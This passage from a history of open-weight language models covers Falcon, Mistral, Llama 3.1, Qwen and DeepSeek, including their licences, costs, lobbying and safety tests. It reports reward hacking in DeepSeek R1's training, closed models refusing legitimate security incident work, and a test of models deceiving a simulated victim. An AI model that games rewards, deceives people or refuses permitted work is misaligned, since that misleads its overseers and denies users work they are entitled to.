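TII's next models were far smaller. Falcon 2 (May 2024) had 11B parameters, Falcon Mamba (August 2024) had 7B and the largest Falcon 3 (December 2024) had 10B. The largest Falcon-H1 (May 2025) had 34B, less than a fifth the size of Falcon-180B. Such models are cheap to train and can run on modest hardware, but they do not compete with the best. TII also kept writing its own licences. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 2 prohibits illegal uses, harming people or animals, spreading harmful falsehoods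 and harassment.

In October 2026 TII launched three models for Arabic. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) describes one of them, a 7B model of the same name designed to understand the Emirati dialect and its cultural context. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to build such a model, so it is a sensible use of public money, even if it attracts less attention abroad than a high leaderboard ranking would.

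The UAE's more ambitious releases now come from another state-backed institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 it helped build Jais, a 13B model for Arabic and English. In 2025 the university and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 released K2 Think, a 32B reasoning model fine-tuned from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On 3 September 2026 the university's model-building institute, IFM, published K2 Horizon, a family of six models. The largest has 375B parameters, and the smallest is meant for devices such as smartwatches.

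IFM also released the training data, the code and copies of the models saved during training, so that researchers could retrace how it built them. This was considerably more than TII published with Falcon. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said the aim was to set a reference point for "a truly open model release", according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

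Falcon's early prominence did not last. TII reached the top of the leaderboard twice in 2023 and then turned to small and specialised models. Epoch AI now ranks Falcon-40B 229th of 248 models, but this is weaker evidence, because almost any model from 2023 would have fallen a long way by now.

### Mistral posts a link

Mistral's founders had worked at two of the laboratories they hoped to challenge: Arthur Mensch at Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix at Meta, where both co-wrote the LLaMA paper. In late September 2023 Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting on Twitter a magnet link, which BitTorrent programs use to find files. Mistral did not say in the post what the file was, and a user who copied the link to Hugging Face added only that Mistral had released it "with no further information".

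In a fuller announcement, Mistral (2023) reported that the 7.3B model beat the 13B version of Llama 2 on every benchmark it used. Mistral also reported that the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on the MMLU exam had 280B parameters in 2021 and about 7B in 2023. At four bits per weight, Mistral 7B took up less than 4 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop could run it. The Apache 2.0 licence had none of Llama 2's limits on large companies or on training other models.

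Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in the same way, posting a magnet link on 8 December and explaining the model three days later. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so it runs much faster than its total size suggests. Mistral reported that the model beat the 70B Llama 2 on most tests and matched or beat GPT-3.5.

### What critics found

The AI safety researcher Paul Röttger put 178 questions to Mistral 7B. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* was based on the answers and on tests by journalists. The model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and for killing a spouse. It was inconsistent, explaining how to attack a woman in the street but refusing to help a man beat his wife and suggesting a therapist.

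Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had either not tested the model's safety or not published the results, although it presented the model as an alternative to Llama 2. Röttger argued that if Mistral meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. Mistral then added a notice that the chat version had no moderation mechanism.

Some people praised the release for leaving users free to decide what a model should say. Mistral argued that open models would let institutions check AI systems for flaws and detect misuse. 404 Media accepted that much of the harmful information was already online, but pointed out that a Google search for how to kill one's wife showed a domestic violence helpline first.

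The release probably added little to what a determined person could do, because Meta had already published Llama 2 base models without refusals. Röttger's complaint about disclosure was harder to answer, since Meta had described its tests and offered a safer chat version, while developers who adopted Mistral's chat model had to find out for themselves how it behaved. Mistral later stated its policy in *Model weights*, which describes its open models as "not tuned for safety", so that users can develop moderation to suit their own purposes.

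### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

Mistral was also trying to influence the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Mensch argued that the law should regulate the products instead. Mistral had an ally in Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser and shareholder. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules.

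Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, hours after Mistral posted Mixtral. They kept binding duties and set stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of openly licensed models below that level are exempt from some of the technical documentation. Mistral therefore got part of what it wanted, but its influence is hard to measure because the German developer Aleph Alpha also lobbied and the French government had its own reasons to protect a national champion.

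### Miqu, Mistral Large and Microsoft

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70B model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users soon noticed that it wrote much like Mistral's commercial models. Mensch confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was a quantised copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by further training Llama 2 so that the company could start working with customers quickly.

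Mensch responded with a good-humoured comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader credit Mistral, whereas Meta had sent copyright notices after the LLaMA leak. Mistral had little to lose by this, since the model was already old and the attention was flattering. But the leak showed that selling customers a model to run on their own machines carries much the same risk as offering it to researchers.

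Mistral announced its new flagship model, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024 and did not publish the weights. Customers could use it through Mistral's own API or through Microsoft's Azure cloud, under a multi-year partnership announced the same day. Microsoft also invested €15 million in Mistral. As with GPT-3, keeping the weights private prevented other companies from hosting the model and charging less than the developer.

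Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. During the negotiations they had heard that strict rules would hurt an independent European champion of open models, and less than three months later Mistral had a closed model and an American partner. Microsoft's €15 million investment gave it little power over Mistral. The stake was less than 1 per cent of the company, which investors had valued at about $2 billion in December, and the British competition authority decided that the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation. The complaint about openness was stronger, since Mistral had used its open models to argue for lighter rules.

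### A mixture of licences

Mistral did not stop publishing weights after the Microsoft deal. It chose terms model by model, as the main releases show.

| Date | Model | Size | Access and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7.3B | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| Dec 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7B (12.9B active) | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| Feb 2024 | Mistral Large | Undisclosed | Closed |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | 141B (39B active) | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
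| May 2024 | Codestral | 22B | Weights; no commercial use |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | 123B | Weights; research only |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Dec 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675B (41B active) | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| Oct 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1T (52B active) | Weights; modified MIT |

For about two years, Mistral mostly gave small models away and charged businesses for the better ones. Mistral Large 2's research licence let academics study the model, but companies had to pay to use it in a product. Large 3 was the first flagship model that Mistral released under Apache 2.0. Microsoft advertised it as "fully open", but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that Mistral disclosed nothing about the training data.

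### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released Large 4, its largest model, much more cautiously than its first. It opened a public preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and waited until 29 October to publish the weights. In between, it kept training the model while cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation. Mistral reported that the final model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models it measured.

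That figure is for the model as published, before any fine-tuning. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral also acknowledged the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier and promised to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. Those improvements will not reach anyone who keeps running the October weights, so there was a fairly strong case for delaying the release until they were ready.

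Mistral argued that it should publish because defenders also need such a model. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, told Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, that closed models may refuse legitimate security work. In July, Anthropic's models had refused much of Hugging Face's work responding to a break-in, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight Chinese model. The example shows that defenders benefit from open weights, but also that they already had a capable alternative to Large 4.

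Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and cybersecurity. The coding claim has some support, because Large 4 scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming agents, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 40. The cybersecurity claim is weaker, because in a chart Mistral published, two Chinese models scored 57 and 56 per cent on a broad index, ahead of Large 4's 51. On a general intelligence index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Large 4 scored 26, compared with 32 for the two best open models in KIberblick's comparison and 59 for Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon.

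Mistral therefore markets its independence as much as its models' performance. Mensch told Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI. Stock said that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worried most about losing access to a closed model. Anthropic's customers had lost access to one for nearly three weeks in June because of a US export-control order. Stock also questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese models. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, though on American chips.

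Weights on a customer's own machines do give that protection. But the standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, so most customers will have to rely on a hosting company. Mistral's licence lets most businesses use and alter the model freely, including in products they sell, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence for any commercial use, however small its revenue. TII had placed a similar restriction on Falcon-180B three years earlier. Mistral has a more obvious reason for it, because it sells access to Large 4 itself and would otherwise have to compete with hosts that had not paid to train the model.

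## 2024: Meta releases the weights of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, a year after Llama 2, along with improved versions of the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models it had released in April. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called the 405B model "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Llama 2 had roughly matched GPT-3.5 when OpenAI was already selling GPT-4. Meta claimed that Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models on sale, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were both less than three months old.

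### The computing behind it

Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives the size as 405 billion parameters and the training text as 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is therefore:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

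That is almost 50 times as much as Meta used for the largest Llama 2, and by the same formula about ten times as much as TII used for Falcon-180B. It is nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 processors, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the training would have taken at least 67 days without breakdowns.

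The Center for AI Policy, an American group that wanted the government to license the most powerful models, noted that its draft law would have required Meta to register Llama 3.1 405B and run basic tests. The draft would have required a full licence application only for models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

### Testing the "frontier" label

The table shows some of the results Meta published, in per cent.

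| Test | Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Nexus | Using software tools | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

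The 405B model beat GPT-4o on nine of Meta's 16 headline results and lost on seven. It beat Claude on eight, lost on six and tied on one, with no Claude score for the remaining one. Many of the gaps were under a point, and Meta chose the tests. But Meta also had people compare the models' answers to about 7,000 prompts, with similar results. In those comparisons, the 405B model was about level with a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude, and trailed Claude in coding and reasoning.

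Outside assessments also placed the model close to its leading rivals. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the model a capability score of 128, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ranks it second of the 67 models Epoch tracked at the time. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* describes it as roughly on par with its rivals from OpenAI and Google.

The label was therefore fair for text. The published Llama models could not interpret images, as GPT-4o and Claude could, because Meta was still developing its image, video and speech versions. "First" was also fair, because Nemotron 4, a 340B model that Nvidia had published the month before, scored only 41.1 per cent on MATH.

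"Open source" was the least accurate part of the label. The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta had described its training data only as coming from "a variety of data sources", whereas the Open Source Initiative's draft standard for AI required enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

### Who could run it

At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so Meta needed two servers to run the model at full precision. Meta also published a version that stored most of the weights in eight bits, which fit on one server. Meta had avoided a mixture-of-experts design to keep training stable, so the model used all 405 billion parameters for every token, while Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, used 12.9 billion.

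If each processor rented for $3 an hour, running one server all year would cost about $210,000. A bank, a government department or a well-funded start-up could afford that, but most individuals and university groups could not. Meta acknowledged that the model was "challenging" for the average developer. Most people who wanted to use the largest model had to go through a host, and more than 25 partner companies offered services for the new models from the first day. Users could choose among suppliers because no single company controlled the weights, but they still had to send their data to someone else's machines.

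### Permission to train on its answers

Few people can run Llama 3.1 405B, but it can still help many others if they are allowed to train smaller models on its answers. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had forbidden this unless the smaller model was also a Llama. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, compared the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 licences line by line and found that Meta had deleted the ban.

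A start-up could now use the 405B model for distillation, much as Meta had done to improve its own 8B and 70B versions. But the licence required anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". This gave Meta free advertising, and a company with its own brand might have found it hard to accept. Meta kept the ban on military use and the exclusion of companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

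### Zuckerberg's case for openness

On the same day, Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. It began with Linux, which overtook closed operating systems because developers could modify it and it cost less. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but Llama 4 was not. The comparison overlooks that many companies share the work of improving Linux, whereas Meta alone paid to train each Llama model. The supply of new models therefore depended on one company's budget and plans.

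Zuckerberg then argued in the letter that developers need models they can adapt, run privately and keep using regardless of what a supplier decides. He put the cost of running the 405B model at about half that of GPT-4o. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's AI, and complained that Apple's rules and fees had long restricted what Meta could build for phones. Meta would lose little by publishing a model, he argued, because competitors were so close behind that no single model gave a lasting lead. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and was using a free model to disrupt the companies ahead of it. Both explanations can be true, and neither affects whether the release was safe.

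In his letter, Zuckerberg distinguished accidental harm from deliberate harm. On accidental harm, he repeated the argument Meta had made for Llama 2, that open models are safer because more people can examine them.

In the letter, Zuckerberg proposed judging the risk of deliberate harm by comparing a model with what a person could already find through a search engine. He accepted that AI might one day help individuals invent new kinds of harm, but argued that governments and large companies would have more computing power and could use the same open models to stop small attackers, much as Meta uses AI to police its social networks. This works best where defence is quick and cheap. For example, a company that finds a software flaw first can fix it within days. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that fast, however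 much computing power they have.

Zuckerberg's letter treated China as a separate problem because a large state has its own resources. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal files small enough to carry on a portable drive. In his view, closed models would leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, and universities and small firms without it. He argued that an open ecosystem, with leading companies working closely with the US government, would give America a lasting lead. Just Security later made a similar case, that open models let American businesses and researchers build on one another's work instead of each paying for training.

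One good reply is that stealing a model takes effort and may fail, whereas publishing one guarantees that China gets it. Another is that Chinese developers can build on a published model as easily as American ones can. But the release gave China less than these replies suggest, because Chinese companies already had strong models. In one of Meta's own tests, on writing deceptive messages, Alibaba's 72B Qwen2 did better than the 405B Llama.

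A year after arguing for openness in the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. In August 2026 he argued for openness again, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Did the model help people attack computers?

Before the release, Meta measured uplift, the extra help a model gives beyond existing tools such as search engines. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes an experiment with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with other technical backgrounds. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated break-in using only the internet, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from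 scouting the network to gaining full control.

| Group | Change in phases completed with Llama | Average time saved per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s |

Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack. Meta concluded that the model gave no meaningful uplift. But results varied so much between people that the experiment could detect only large effects, so it is fairer to conclude that the model did not give a very large uplift. A 22 per cent increase in the phases novices completed would be meaningful if it were real.

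The design could also have distorted the result in either direction. Everyone used Llama second, so practice in the first hour may have made the model look more helpful than it was. It may also have looked less helpful than it was, because some volunteers were short of time in the second hour and some waited for Llama to finish long answers to give the researchers a complete record.

Wan and colleagues also had models try to trick another language model, playing the victim, into actions such as opening a harmful attachment. They used versions of Llama without safety training, as a real attacker could. Four people rated a sample of the conversations for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. The 405B Llama averaged 2.62, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B. Real people might be harder or easier to fool than a simulated victim.

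In a third test, the 70B and 405B models tried to carry out a ransomware attack on their own. They found open network services but never broke in. The researchers had not fine-tuned the models for the task or given them elaborate planning software, and they warned that a skilled attacker who did so might get further. This is a serious limitation of the test for an open-weight release, because attackers can keep improving their tools for years after the developer finishes testing.

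Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that the danger of a model depends not only on its capabilities but also on whether attackers adopt it and how much damage it would let them do. In their case study, they found that leading models usually complied with requests for help with cyberattacks but answered with only moderate accuracy, and they rated the risk as moderate.

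### The chemical and biological test

To assess the risk from chemical and biological weapons, Meta asked teams of two to spend six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. The teams had either no relevant training or a moderate amount. Control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama, which could search the web, run calculations and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists scored four stages of each plan (obtaining the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it) on qualities such as scientific accuracy and the chance of success.

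*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no significant uplift overall, for either model (70B or 405B), or for either type of scenario (chemical or biological). Meta judged the risk of release to be low.

The tools made this a more demanding test than asking a chatbot questions. But outsiders can't judge how precise the result was, because Meta published neither the number of teams nor their scores. It said only that a preliminary study had shown the sample to be large enough. The test also measured planning on paper, while much of the difficulty of making such weapons is in the laboratory work. It did not cover experts, who might use a model differently from beginners.

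Meta published several filters with the model. One of them, Llama Guard 3, reduced prohibited answers in English by 86 per cent when it checked both questions and answers, but it roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused. The filters were useful to companies offering a service to the public, but they did not protect against an attacker running the model privately.

### No image models for the European Union

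Days before the release, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its forthcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts, rather than about the AI Act. The text-only 405B model was available in Europe.

Meta carried out the plan in September with Llama 3.2, which included 11B and 90B models that could interpret images. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates a separate use policy, which gave no rights in the image models to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models.

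This weakened the letter's promise that developers would control their own future. A European company that had built on Llama 3.1 could keep using it, but Meta could exclude the company from the next version at will.

### ChatBIT and the US military

On 1 November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted a Llama model. Six researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had described the system, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. They fine-tuned a 13B model on 100,000 military dialogue records to gather intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. Either way, it was far weaker than Llama 3.1 405B.

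The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they had measured this or whether the armed forces were using the system. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But she was comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data. Stanford had turned LLaMA into a passable chatbot with 52,000 examples, so 100,000 could teach a model to answer in a military style. They could not make a 13B model much better at reasoning, which is a stronger reason than Pineau's to doubt that ChatBIT was very useful.

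*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) took the work more seriously. Cheung told Pomfret and Pang that it was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models for military purposes. Researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker had also used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare, and another paper described using Llama for policing. Meta said any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop it. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep such technology from China, because American and Chinese scientists collaborated so much.

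Three days after the report, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Meta would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. He presented this as a way to make American open models a world standard. Gizmodo pointed out that it departed from Meta's ban on military use. The timing makes the announcement look like a response to the ChatBIT story, although an agreement involving many agencies and companies must have taken longer than three days to prepare.

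The PLA's researchers had used Llama despite the ban, but American contractors had needed an exception. Scale AI, an American data company, soon offered Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for tasks such as planning military operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. In September 2025, Meta announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that it was extending the exception to allied governments.

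## 2023–2026: Qwen, DeepSeek and the market shock of January 2025

Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud computing company, published the weights of its first Qwen model in August 2023, about two weeks after Meta released Llama 2. DeepSeek, a much smaller company in Hangzhou, published its first models that November. Both companies' models improved quickly, but Chinese open-weight models became front-page news only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before.

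### Qwen's sizes and licences

The licence for the first model, Qwen-7B, was much like Llama 2's. A company with more than 100 million monthly users needed Alibaba's permission to use the model commercially, and nobody could use its outputs to improve a competing language model. Alibaba then moved most of the family to Apache 2.0.

| Date | Model | Size | Access and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Qwen-7B | 7B | Weights; Alibaba's own licence |
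| June 2024 | Qwen2 | 0.5B to 72B | Weights; Apache 2.0, except the 72B (own licence) |
| Sept 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | Weights; Apache 2.0, except the 3B (research only) and 72B (own licence) |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| Sept 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1T | Closed |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8 | Up to 2.4T | Weights; licence varies by version |
| Nov 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4T | Closed |
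| Dec 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35B (3B active) | Weights; Apache 2.0 |

Qwen's range of sizes helped it spread. Qwen3 came in eight sizes, compared with three for Llama 3.1. At four bits per weight, the smallest Qwen3 model takes up about 0.3 gigabytes and the largest nearly 120, so a developer could use the same family on a phone, a laptop and a server.

Alibaba could afford to give these models away because it runs China's largest cloud computing business. A company that builds a product on a free model still needs servers to run it, and Alibaba rents them out.

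The same business gives Alibaba a reason to keep its best model closed, since customers then have to rent it from Alibaba. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September. But in August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following week, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* for the state-run Global Times.

Three months later Alibaba again withheld the weights of its flagship model. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that developers could use the new model only through Alibaba's own API and apps. Alibaba charged $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for overseas users of Qwen3.8-Max, so it did not use its position as sole provider to raise the price, at least at first. Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the open-weight Kimi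 K3.1 scored 67.2. Since a model better at that kind of work was already available to download, Alibaba's motive was more likely commercial than related to safety.

Alibaba still publishes the smaller versions. In early December it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which handles text, images and video, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

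### When Qwen overtook Llama

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face. By their count, Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026 it had almost twice as many, 942.1 million to 476.0 million. (China Daily, a state newspaper, ran the headline *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) that August.)

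Download counts favour small models because automated systems download them repeatedly. Six Qwen3 models of 8B parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. The counts also miss most of the use inside large companies, where one download can serve thousands of people.

The models people fine-tune are a better sign of what developers rely on. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted models on Hugging Face rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. Lambert and Brand find that Qwen first led on this measure in June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam. The lasting rise began with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and from May 2025 Qwen's share stayed at 40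 per cent or more. Developers had therefore started to move from Llama to Qwen some months before R1 appeared.

The ranking is different on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. In January 2026 DeepSeek handled 31.1 per cent of its open-model traffic and Xiaomi, another Chinese company, 27.2 per cent, while Meta's share had fallen to zero. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, which puts a family with many versions at a disadvantage. Still, they suggest that Qwen leads among people who adapt small models and DeepSeek among people who pay someone else to run a large one.

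### Why DeepSeek publishes its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. In July 2024 he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr why he favored openness. He argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead when the technology is changing so fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned, and said that publishing their work earned respect that helped attract talented people. He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute original research after years of following others.

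Zuckerberg made the first argument in his open letter that same month. DeepSeek could act on it more easily because High-Flyer funded the company and no outside investor was waiting for revenue.

### V3 and its licence

On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37B of its 671B parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had reported the same for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier.

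DeepSeek released V3's code under the MIT licence and the original weights under its own licence. That licence allowed commercial use but prohibited military use, exploiting minors and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, among other things. As with BLOOM, anyone who passed on the model or an altered version had to impose the same restrictions. DeepSeek dropped the restrictions for an updated model, V3-0324, which it released under the MIT licence in March 2025. R1 had the MIT licence from the start.

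### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying the number of processor hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The processors were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with US export controls on sales to China.

| Stage | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
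| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million GPU hours for V3 is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different formulas and predicts about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's figure.

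Most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, while Llama used all 405B. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in eight bits instead of the usual 16. It scheduled the work so that processors kept calculating while they exchanged data, which partly made up for the H800's slow links.

But $5.6 million was not what it cost DeepSeek to become able to build V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* itself excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the design and data. The figure also leaves out:

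- salaries
- the collection and preparation of the training text
- the purchase of the processors, which would have cost about $61 million if each of the 2,048 had cost $30,000
- the training of the early R1 models that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning.

Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

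The fair comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the cost of another single training run. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least 67 days on 16,384 processors, which comes to about $53 million at $2 per processor-hour. DeepSeek had therefore trained a model of similar ability for roughly a tenth of the price. That was a big saving, but much smaller than people inferred by comparing the $5.6 million with an American company's entire data-centre budget.

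### How R1 learned to reason

R1 was DeepSeek's response to o1, which OpenAI had launched in September 2024. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI did not publish its method and showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) described a method in detail, and DeepSeek let users read the model's full reasoning.

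DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from the V3 base model. Developers normally begin by training a model to imitate good answers, but DeepSeek skipped that stage and gave the model problems whose answers a program could check. The program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran its code for programming problems on a set of tests. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and, separately, for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

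The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, that each of those earns one point, and that all 16 are in the right format. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing about correctness from that question, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. PPO, an older method, needs a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt is going.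 GRPO saves memory and computation by doing without one.

DeepSeek repeated this step 10,400 times, using 32 questions each time. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, presumably because attempts that included checking and backtracking were correct more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

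Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that the model developed without being taught. That is true of the reinforcement learning, but the base model's training text already contained a lot of step-by-step reasoning. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, close to when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Guo and colleagues credit the higher limit with a jump in both length and performance, so not all of the improvement was spontaneous.

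R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples and finished with more reinforcement learning, in which reward models also scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 steps, because training against them for longer taught the model to score well without giving better answers.

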